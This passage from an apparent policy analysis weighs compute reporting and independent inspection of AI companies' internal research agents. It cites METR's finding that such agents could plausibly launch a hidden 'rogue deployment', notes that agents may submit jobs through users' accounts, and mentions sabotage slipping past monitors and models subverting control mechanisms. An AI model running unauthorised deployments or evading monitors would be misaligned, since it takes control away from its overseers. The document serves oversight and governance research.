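Industry groups also argue that any such rules should be national. A coalition led by CalChamber (2024) said in March that the federal government was already dealing with AI safety and that SB 1047 would add confusion to increasingly fragmented rules. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill's requirements "premature" and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Anthropic supported SB 53 the following year but agreed that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic said that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington".

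Later events support Anthropic's position. About five months after the U.S. Chamber warned of duplication, President Trump revoked the order behind the federal reporting rule, leaving no federal compute reports for a state to duplicate. Requirements also vary less between jurisdictions than they might have, because California and New York ask for the same internal-use summaries. Delaney and colleagues designed their guide so that one report would suit both states and the EU.

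Differences between state rules would be a more serious problem for compute figures than for written arguments. Regulators in every state could read the same argument, but if California counted reinforcement learning as training and New York counted it as inference, a company would have to sort its records twice. States therefore have a good reason to agree on definitions before requiring figures, and if they failed to agree, there would be a good reason for a federal standard.

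### Delays, indices, totals and annexes

People who want disclosure have proposed several ways to protect companies' secrets, including delayed publication. Charnock and colleagues suggest a short delay for information about how internal models relate to public ones, and companies could delay compute figures too. A delay works well for temporary secrets, such as a training run that will soon lead to a product. It gives less protection to long-term practices, such as giving half of research compute to agents, and it makes the figures less useful to anyone who wants to act on them.

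An index hides the absolute amounts and shows only growth. But if one amount leaked, such as the two million GPU-hours behind a starting value of 100, anyone who saw it could work out every other figure in the series. An index would also do nothing to prevent a race, because it would still show fast growth, which would alarm a rival.

The industry totals that Chan and colleagues suggest hide less than they seem to when there are only a few companies. In the earlier example, five developers each use 22 units until one doubles its use, and the public sees the total rise by 20%. Each of the other four can subtract its own 22 units and see that its rivals' use rose 25%, from 88 to 110. It doesn't know which rival grew, but may be able to guess from news of a large new data centre.

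Totals reveal more about individual companies when the companies differ in size. Suppose the five use 70, 40, 10, 7 and 5 units, for a total of 132. The second-largest company can subtract its own 40 to get 92. If it estimates from public information that the three small companies use about 20 between them, it will put the largest at 72, close to the true 70. The public can't make this calculation without knowing the second company's figure. Competitors could therefore learn more than anyone else from a published total, although it would still hide a good deal if the companies were similar in size.

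A confidential annex answers the secrecy objection more fully. Delaney and colleagues already want a separate annex on insider threats, since a description of the company's defences could help a malicious employee. Compute amounts could go in a confidential annex too. The Commerce Department planned something similar. According to the law firm Locke Lord (2024), it would treat everything companies submitted as confidential under the Defense Production Act. The trade groups still objected to the frequency of the reports, so confidentiality would probably not end industry opposition. Confidential annexes would also leave the public no better informed, and officials would need to store them securely. Delaney and colleagues add that developers should consider whether misbehaving AI systems could access the information reported.

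### What a developer can leave out

The main problem with relying on assessments is that companies write their own. Suppose the first company in the example increases its agents' jobs from 1,000 a month to 10,000. It reports that its monitor catches 90% of planted sabotage, that the agents' permissions haven't changed and that there have been no incidents. All of this is true, but a reader wouldn't know that the expected number of undetected sabotaged jobs had risen from one a month to ten.

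The guide's standards would help only a little. Under the guide, a developer that omits one of the listed kinds of evidence should explain why it would be uninformative. METR did this in its assessment of GPT-5, saying that the model's limited abilities as an agent made certain sabotage tests unnecessary. But Delaney and colleagues list the compute spent on experiments that models designed, but not the compute grant or the number of jobs without human approval, so a developer could omit both without explanation. Developers should also present the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions. A candid company would mention the extra jobs there, but another could choose a different counterargument.

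The guide's criteria for when a system needs a safety case also omit the number of copies and the compute those copies receive. A system needs a safety case if it is riskier than any the developer has released, which Delaney and colleagues say happens when it is more capable, has weaker safeguards or comes from a novel training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. A company that gave a hundred times more compute to agents running on a public model might conclude that it needed no new safety case.

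Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because published frameworks create a written record that regulators can use if a safety claim later proves wrong. That should deter false statements, but omissions leave much less of a record. Chan and colleagues are more worried, suggesting that companies might understate how much research they have automated for fear of government intervention.

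Reporting both risk assessments and amounts would close much of the gap. Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, argued for something similar on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. He asked Commerce to expand its quarterly reports to give a truer picture of safety practices and adversarial testing, and to set up a register of large concentrations of chips.

A developer could also include the amounts in its safety case by stating the limits within which its argument holds. The first company might write that its assessment applies as long as its agents run no more than 2,000 unapproved jobs a month and cannot change the next model's training code. On the earlier assumptions, that would allow about two undetected sabotaged jobs a month, and the company would have to defend that figure. If the agents exceeded the limit, the safety case would no longer hold and the company would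 have to give the regulator a new one. The regulator would then know both the amount and why it mattered, but would still rely on the company to count the jobs honestly.

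## The case for independent inspection

People who favour inspection think a written report is worth little until someone outside the company can check it. A developer that promises to keep its agents under 2,000 unapproved jobs a month can report 1,900 when they ran 19,000. This could be an honest mistake, because the company itself may not know the right figure if agents submit jobs through their users' accounts.

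In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that publishing more information wouldn't solve this, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent experts to see the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do.

Testing a model is no substitute for inspecting how the company uses it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before its release. By then the company may have used the model internally for months. Many risks also depend on the procedures and controls around a model, and testing the model can't show how much compute the company gives its agents or what it lets them do.

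### METR's inspection of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, assessed the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside AI companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used the models internally.

METR asked about the agents' means, motive and opportunity, the same three questions that Delaney and colleagues use. On means, the companies described what their agents did, and METR ran its own tests. On motive, the companies privately reported incidents of misbehaviour, and METR considered what their training methods rewarded. On opportunity, the companies described their monitoring, and a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring software. According to *METR’s first Frontier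 Risk Report*, Backlist's repost of METR's announcement, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company could then approve the non-public evidence that METR disclosed.

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating without people's knowledge or permission, and plausibly had a motive to. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

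The *Progress Report* does not mention compute grants, GPU-hours or permission lists among the facts the companies supplied. The companies' accounts of internal use may have covered permissions in outline, but it is unclear whether any company gave METR a compute figure. Such figures would be directly relevant to METR's conclusions, because a rogue deployment needs chips. A company that could match every hour of chip time to an authorised job would have a good chance of noticing a rogue deployment before it had any other reason to investigate.

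### A review of Anthropic's evidence

METR has also reviewed individual company reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR again had access to the unredacted text when it reviewed a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

The review most relevant to compute is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. Anthropic had claimed in its February risk report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so the claim depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR found several faults in that survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its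 tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees would have chosen it even if each had put the chance at 45%.

Five of the 16 participants first gave some other answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Correspondence with METR showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the mistake, which a reader of the published report could not have found.

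METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but thought the report didn't give enough evidence to establish it. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. Public use can't provide such evidence about a model that only its developer runs.

METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example by running and analysing all the experiments while people chose the direction. It suggested that Anthropic report earlier signs of progress, such as spending on the various inputs to AI research. Even after seeing confidential evidence, METR wanted figures close to those that supporters of compute reporting ask for.

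### What an auditor could see

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, which would make such reviews more regular and thorough. Outside experts would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against relevant standards. The audit would cover the whole company, because an auditor who examined only a public product might correctly find it well controlled but miss an internal tool with broader permissions. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. For instance, if a company gave its agents new tools, a finding about its earlier setup might lapse.

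Auditors would also need to know how much computing hardware the company has and how that hardware is divided among uses. Brundage and colleagues note that a company that cannot account for its own compute may not fully understand what it is doing, or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

The four proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) differ a good deal in what auditors would learn about compute. The cost estimates are very rough.

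| Level | Length | Compute records the auditor sees | What the auditor could detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | None specified | Obvious gaps between policies and documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Records of how the company allocates compute | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of where they came from | Major training runs that the company did not disclose | Several million dollars a year |
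| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the company's infrastructure | Even relatively small hidden training runs and inference jobs | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought the two higher levels might be ready during 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

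Checking a report on agents' compute would take at least AAL-2. At that level, auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the records they sample are typical. Even AAL-3 could miss much of what agents do. Brundage and colleagues' sample finding for AAL-3 is that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed threshold, but a thousand agent jobs of 20 GPU-hours each could all fall below that threshold. An auditor interested in agents would have to add up the small jobs.

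Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for it. They also propose a nonprofit body to supervise auditors and revoke the accreditation of bad ones.

### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reproduces the text of his pledge, under which the evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed immediately, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then signed the White House accord, which also provides for outside auditors.

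Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that Anthropic had started giving this access to a METR team. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. This is an improvement on the May review, when Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, though it never used that right.

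METR can probably find out how much compute Anthropic's agents receive, since Reuters does not list compute among the subjects that are off limits to METR. But METR may not be able to publish the amount, because Anthropic gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to make public. Anthropic says it is giving evaluators deep access so that they can share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" instead. METR could perhaps confirm that a figure in a confidential filing was correct without publishing it.

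Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish its review. A middle tier of evaluators will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI signed up four assessors, which it named on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

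- **Apollo Research** will place six people inside the company for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that align or control them, including during internal use.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test its monitoring.
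- **Transluce**, another AI evaluator, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

None of them is assigned to check how much compute OpenAI's agents receive or what the agents may do. Apollo comes closest because one of its two planned reports will cover internal deployment. But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots and the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short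 of what Altman promised. The comparison with METR's position at Anthropic supports his argument.

The pilots had barely begun by December. Even if Transluce started its six-week pilot on 13 November, the day it announced the project, it would not finish until 25 December. Apollo's four-month pilot could not end before mid-March 2027.

### Records for checking a compute figure

An inspector needs records to check a company's reported figure against. Most records that could be used show how much compute the company has or uses in total, but not how much of it agents control.

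| Record | Who keeps it | Does it show total compute? | Does it show which jobs agents launched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler logs | The developer | Yes, for the clusters they cover | Yes, if agents have their own accounts |
| Cloud billing and usage data | The cloud provider | Yes, for rented chips | Probably not |
| Chip purchases | The seller and the buyer | Only the maximum possible | No |
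| Power use | The utility and the data centre's operator | Roughly | No |
| Staff testimony | Employees | Roughly | Yes, but seldom in exact amounts |

A job scheduler queues jobs and assigns them to chips. Its log normally shows which account submitted each job, how many chips the job used and for how long. The log may also contain each account's limits, which would show the compute grant. If agents work through people's accounts, the inspector can look for the agents' jobs by matching commands in the scheduler's log with those in the agents' own activity logs.

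The scheduler is less useful for inference, because a company may run a model for weeks as a single job that serves customers, staff and agents. To divide that job's chip time among them, the inspector would need the log of individual requests.

The hypothetical developer from earlier shows why checking a company's total compute isn't enough to verify its agents' share. It reported that agents' compute doubled from 22 units to 44, out of 100 in each quarter. Suppose that in the first quarter it attributed 18 units of experiments to people, but agents had launched a third of them through their users' accounts. The agents' true total was then 28 units, and their compute rose by 57% instead of doubling. The company used 100 units either way, so its cloud bills, chip purchases and electricity meters would be consistent with the wrong report.

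Chip purchases put an upper limit on a company's compute, but the limit is usually far too high to help estimate how much its agents get. A company with 100,000 H200 chips could use at most 216 million GPU-hours in a 90-day quarter. If it raised its agents' grant for experiments from 20,000 GPU-hours a month to 200,000, the new grant would still be less than 0.3% of that maximum. Purchase records also leave out rented chips and do not show how many of the company's own chips are idle.

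Power use is better evidence of activity, because a busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one. It could expose a company that claimed to have stopped a large training run while its data centre kept drawing full power. But it can't show whether a researcher or an agent launched an experiment, because the experiment uses the same electricity either way.

Employees can describe things that logs don't record, such as a manager who approves agents' requests without reading them. But they have to feel free to talk, and California's whistleblower protections may not cover the engineers who allocate chips. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators,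 which OpenAI disputes. One said his former colleagues were afraid to speak.

OpenAI also controls what Apollo can learn from OpenAI's staff. UA.News says Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI selects, although Apollo can suggest names. Under terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. METR has proposed private interviews, which would let staff speak more freely.

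### Cloud companies as intermediaries

The company under inspection keeps its own scheduler logs, so it could alter them. A developer that rents chips can't alter its cloud provider's records as easily. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose using cloud providers as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as governments use banks to help detect money laundering. A provider would record each large customer's compute use, verify some of what the customer told regulators and, in some cases, cut off a customer that broke the rules. It would also help protect models from theft.

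Cloud providers already have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their chips. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell whether a large job is training or inference and how much compute it uses, without reading the customer's code or data. If a developer reported 100 units of compute and its providers had billed it for 130, a regulator would know to ask about the other 30. If a developer rents from several providers, someone would have to add up their records.

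The method is much less useful for finding out what agents did. Heim and colleagues say a provider currently can't verify finer details of a job, such as what data it trains on, without access to the customer's code and data. It probably can't verify who launched the job either. The provider may see which account submitted it, but that helps only if the developer gives agents their own accounts. The provider would also struggle to tell internal inference from inference for the developer's customers, because the same models may do both on the same chips. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing services will eventually let a provider's customers prove finer details without revealing their data, but this needs more research.

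When a developer owns its data centres, no outside company bills it for chip time. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that supply their own compute, so that a developer couldn't escape them by calling its use internal. The developer would then have to keep records, but it would be verifying its own figures. A provider that is a close commercial partner would be only a somewhat better check, because it has so much at stake that it has little incentive to report its customer. The researchers mention Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. For a developer's own data centre, outsiders can track only chip purchases and power use, which don't show who launched a job, so they need access inside the company to learn about its agents.

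### Consent and authority

So far, AI companies have decided for themselves whether to admit outside inspectors. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it lacks independence and staff, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. In his pledge, Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority, and the bank can't remove them.

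Gyges is right about authority but goes too far in dismissing the checks as meaningless. METR found a mistake in Anthropic's report and publicly called its evidence inadequate. A harder problem is that a company may withdraw access when it has most to hide, or never grant it. An oversight body can also fail to use the access it has. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that in August, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of that month's risk report but had not.

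Legislation could allow inspection without the developer's consent. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* calls on Congress to make third-party evaluation mandatory, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Courts can also compel disclosure. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. If the case proceeds, the state could seek records of what the agents did and who authorised it, but a lawsuit after an incident does not replace routine checks.

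### Confidentiality and payment

An evaluator with full access may still not be free to publish what it finds. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Both companies have since made concessions. Apollo says OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and that Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. If Apollo wrote that it could not verify how OpenAI's agents used compute, readers would at least know that the question was open.

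Confidentiality is less of a problem if the evaluator can report to a regulator. California's Office of Emergency Services already receives internal-use summaries that the public can't see, and an evaluator could tell the agency whether a figure in one was accurate. The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI are meant to produce public reports, and the published terms do not describe a way for evaluators to report to a regulator.

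Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a further worry. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would not meet. Goodfire's position is also awkward. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire is said to have turned the approach down.

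METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it model access and tokens. Personal connections are harder to avoid. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those companies' employees.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that staff observe a waiting period before moving between an auditor and a developer. From AAL-3 upwards, they want someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. New York's registration scheme is a possible model because developers will pay its running costs. A state could charge developers for inspections in the same way and choose the inspectors itself.

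### Staffing and security

Few people can do this work, and the same organisations keep appearing. METR has a team at Anthropic and two assessments planned at OpenAI, and it also has to repeat its cross-company report. Brundage and colleagues want the supply of auditors to grow quickly, but warn that haste could reduce audits to box-ticking.

A shortage of inspectors matters less for checking compute than for judging whether a model is safe, because an inspector can check a sample of jobs instead of every one. If a company has wrongly labelled 1% of its jobs as launched by people, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). A small team could trace 300 jobs whether the company ran 50,000 or five million. The inspector should give larger jobs a greater chance of selection, since one mislabelled training run could matter more than a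 thousand short tests. Sampling won't find jobs that the company has kept out of the log, so the inspector also has to compare the log's total with cruder records, such as cloud bills or power use.

Inspectors also create a security risk, because each one is another person who could leak secrets or have a laptop hacked. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The access needed to check compute is less dangerous than the access needed to test a model, because job logs and account records contain no model weights, though a competitor could learn a good deal about the company's research from them. An inspector could read them on site and take away only a statement of whether the reported figure was right and how far off it might be.

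## What developers have published and what can be estimated from it

Outsiders can learn a fair amount about how much work internal agents do at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not how much compute either company has granted them. Both companies published figures on automated research in 2026, though no law required it. The figures express compute only as percentages or as dollars at retail prices, so outsiders have to estimate the amount. Reasonable estimates for Anthropic's agents range from 300 chips to more than 400,000.

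### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, is mostly about output. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. The number of lines is an even worse guide to compute, because an agent can write a thousand lines for a few dollars or test a one-line change overnight on a thousand chips.

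The article also shows that at least one agent could experiment on live training jobs. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one setting at a time, and in about two hours found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes. In the article, Anthropic does not say whether a person approved each change or how many chips the agent could have used.

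In September, Anthropic published measurements that it plans to update regularly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to AL4 on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy) devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Anthropic scored the work from internal records such as Slack messages. This share of work can't be converted into a share of compute, because one large training run may use more chips than thousands of small tasks.

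In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor screened every action before the agent took it. It checked more than a billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000, or about 21,000 in total. A separate system reviewed transcripts afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Software therefore gives the final approval for nearly everything these agents do, which is probably the most informative public fact about their authority.

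It fits a description by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. In July he placed Anthropic on the third of his steps of AI adoption. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) summarises that step as automated development in which people manage only by exception. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of AL4, under which a person approves the agent's output, unless that person approves finished work without checking much of how it was produced.

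Anthropic's September figures show that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July went to safety work. For research that AI drove, the share was about 12%. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic treated these figures as conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capabilities equally. Neither news report gives an amount in chips, FLOP or dollars.

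To calculate the 12%, Anthropic must have measured or estimated all the compute that AI-driven research used that week. It therefore had something close to the figure that supporters of compute reporting want, and published a ratio based on it.

Anthropic's risk reports are less useful to an outsider. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February 2026 report relies substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR was also able to ask the company more than two dozen questions. It suggested that Anthropic report spending on research inputs, which implies that the published report lacked those figures.

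The public argument about Claude Mythos Preview has been about productivity. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall rate of progress through productivity gains would take about ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this, guessing that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. Knowing how much experiment compute Anthropic's staff and agents had would help settle the question, because people who write code faster may still have to wait for chips.

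### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reports its agents' activity per researcher. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), it announced that it had an automated "research intern" capable of well-defined tasks under human direction. It updated the activity figures in a second post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

| Daily use of coding agents, at OpenAI's API list prices | Mid-August | September | October |
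|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | More than $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| Researcher at the 90th percentile | More than $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The August figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), and the September figures come from Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Finance.ua's *OpenAI раскрыла, сколько ее исследователи тратят на ИИ-агентов для программирования* reports a July median of only $162.

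These sums are what an outside customer would pay for the same tokens, not what OpenAI spends. They track token volume only while prices are steady, but ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* cites an index showing that the market price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June to 99 cents on 5 September.

OpenAI also measures agents' time in "agent-workdays", each of which is eight hours of continuous work by an agent. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the November update gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5. More than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and more than 10%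 were running at least 16.

The dollar figures have grown faster than agent time. Dividing $600 by 3.1 gives about $190 per agent-workday in August, and dividing $2,400 by 5.7 gives about $420 in the later figures. The comparison is rough because it divides a median researcher's use by what are probably averages for all researchers. But it suggests that agents came to use more tokens per hour, or more expensive ones, which a report of hours alone would not show.

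Both measures leave out the experiments. OpenAI's agents launch training runs. They succeed without help 35% of the time, compared with 79% for monitoring runs already under way. Help Net Security reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, which OpenAI said coincided with wider use of its Codex coding agent and more available compute. That figure doesn't show how many of the experiments agents launched or how large they were.

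On permissions, OpenAI says that people still set research priorities and decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" systems. This covers the largest decisions but leaves unclear whether people also approve ordinary training jobs. Requiring human approval also does not guarantee close review. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that he barely looks at raw code anymore.

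Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a Ukrainian report, describes a separate OpenAI post on safety during development. According to the report, OpenAI runs its riskiest workloads in strengthened sandboxes isolated from the internet, and monitoring can use about 20% as much inference compute as the activity it checks. If that is right, agents that use 100 units of inference compute could need another 20 for monitoring, which a report on internal inference should list separately.

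In OpenAI's November survey, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. They would have had trouble answering without some idea of how much compute their team had. OpenAI therefore probably has team budgets it could report, although a team's budget is not the same as a limit on its agents' compute.

### What each company has disclosed

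The table covers the six things an outsider would most want to know. "No known figure" means that neither the companies' descriptions of their figures nor press accounts of them include one for that item.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Published for one platform: about 30,000 at once | Partly published: agent-workdays and simultaneous agents per researcher |
| Share of work | Published: Claude leads 26% of AI research and development | Partly published: success rates by task |
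| Internal inference | No known figure | Partly published: use per researcher, in dollars at list prices |
| Experiment compute launched by agents | Partly published: the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety, but no amount | No known figure |
| Spending ceilings | No known figure | No known figure |
| Permissions | Partly published: a monitor screens every action | Partly published: people decide whether to scale, pause or deploy |

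The most important omission is spending ceilings, because a ceiling sets how much compute agents are allowed to use. An OpenAI researcher whose agents use $23,000 worth of tokens a day may be close to a limit or have none. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has proposed thresholds at which its metrics would trigger limits on automated research.

Google has disclosed at least one comparable figure. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code, which engineers then approve. The figure covers Google as a whole, so it is weak evidence about agents at Google DeepMind, the division that builds its frontier models. Bodkin and colleagues describe only Anthropic's and OpenAI's metrics when discussing what companies publish on automated research. Meta and xAI may have published something similar, but if so it has attracted much less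 attention.

Even Anthropic's and OpenAI's agent counts are not comparable. An OpenAI researcher uses an average of 5.7 agent-workdays a day, which is equivalent to 1.9 agents running around the clock. At that rate, OpenAI would need nearly 16,000 researchers to match Anthropic's 30,000 simultaneous agents, which is presumably far more than it has. More likely, the companies count different things. Anthropic includes engineering as well as research, and its count may include agents that are waiting for a job to finish, whereas OpenAI counts continuous work.

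### An estimate from 30,000 agents

Anthropic's agent count is the best public starting point for estimating compute. If each of the 30,000 agents writes 50 tokens a second, together they write 1.5 million tokens a second. If one chip can produce 500 to 5,000 tokens a second across all the agents it serves, the agents need 300 to 3,000 chips.

Those rates are guesses, but the first can be roughly checked against Anthropic's monitoring figures. In August, 30,000 agents working around the clock would have run for about 22 million agent-hours. If they made a billion decisions in that time, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. At 50 tokens a second, an agent would write 4,000 tokens for each decision, which seems like a lot if many decisions are as simple as opening a file or running a command. Perhaps the agents spend much of their time waiting. The monitor may also have covered agents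 on other platforms, in which case these 30,000 made even fewer decisions each.

The larger problem is that the calculation counts only what an agent writes, when an agent also has to read code, logs and its own earlier work. Costs are a better basis because they cover both reading and writing. Inference for each of Anthropic's deception agents cost about $4 an hour, so 30,000 similar agents would cost about $120,000 an hour.

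An outsider needs a rental price to convert that into a number of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites long-term prices from August 2025 of $1.30 to $1.60 an hour per H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. At $1.50, the agents' $120,000 would rent 80,000 H100-equivalents. If the $4 is a retail price, though, some of it is profit. Epoch AI considers gross margins of 40% to 80% for Anthropic, which would leave $0.80 to $2.40 an hour for computing and reduce the estimate to between 16,000 and 48,000.

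That is still at least five times the highest estimate based on writing speed, probably in large part because agents also read tokens. At the index price of 99 cents per million tokens, $4 buys about four million tokens an hour, or 1,100 a second. Claude Opus 4.8 presumably costs more than the market average, but even at five times the index price, $4 would buy over 200 tokens a second, most of which the agent would read. The deception agents may also have been busier than a typical agent on the platform.

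These estimates exclude the compute used by experiments that the agents launch. Anthropic's earlier project on training a strong model with a weaker supervisor cost $22 per agent-hour for tokens and training combined, a figure that can be used to roughly correct for this. At that rate, 30,000 agents would cost $660,000 an hour, enough to rent 440,000 H100-equivalents.

| Basis of the estimate | Chips for 30,000 agents | Experiments included? |
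|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens a second per agent, 500 to 5,000 per chip | 300–3,000 | No |
| $4 an hour per agent, less a margin of 40% to 80% | 16,000–48,000 | No |
| $4 an hour per agent, all spent on chips | 80,000 | No |
| $22 an hour per agent, all spent on chips | 440,000 | Yes, at the rate of one research project |

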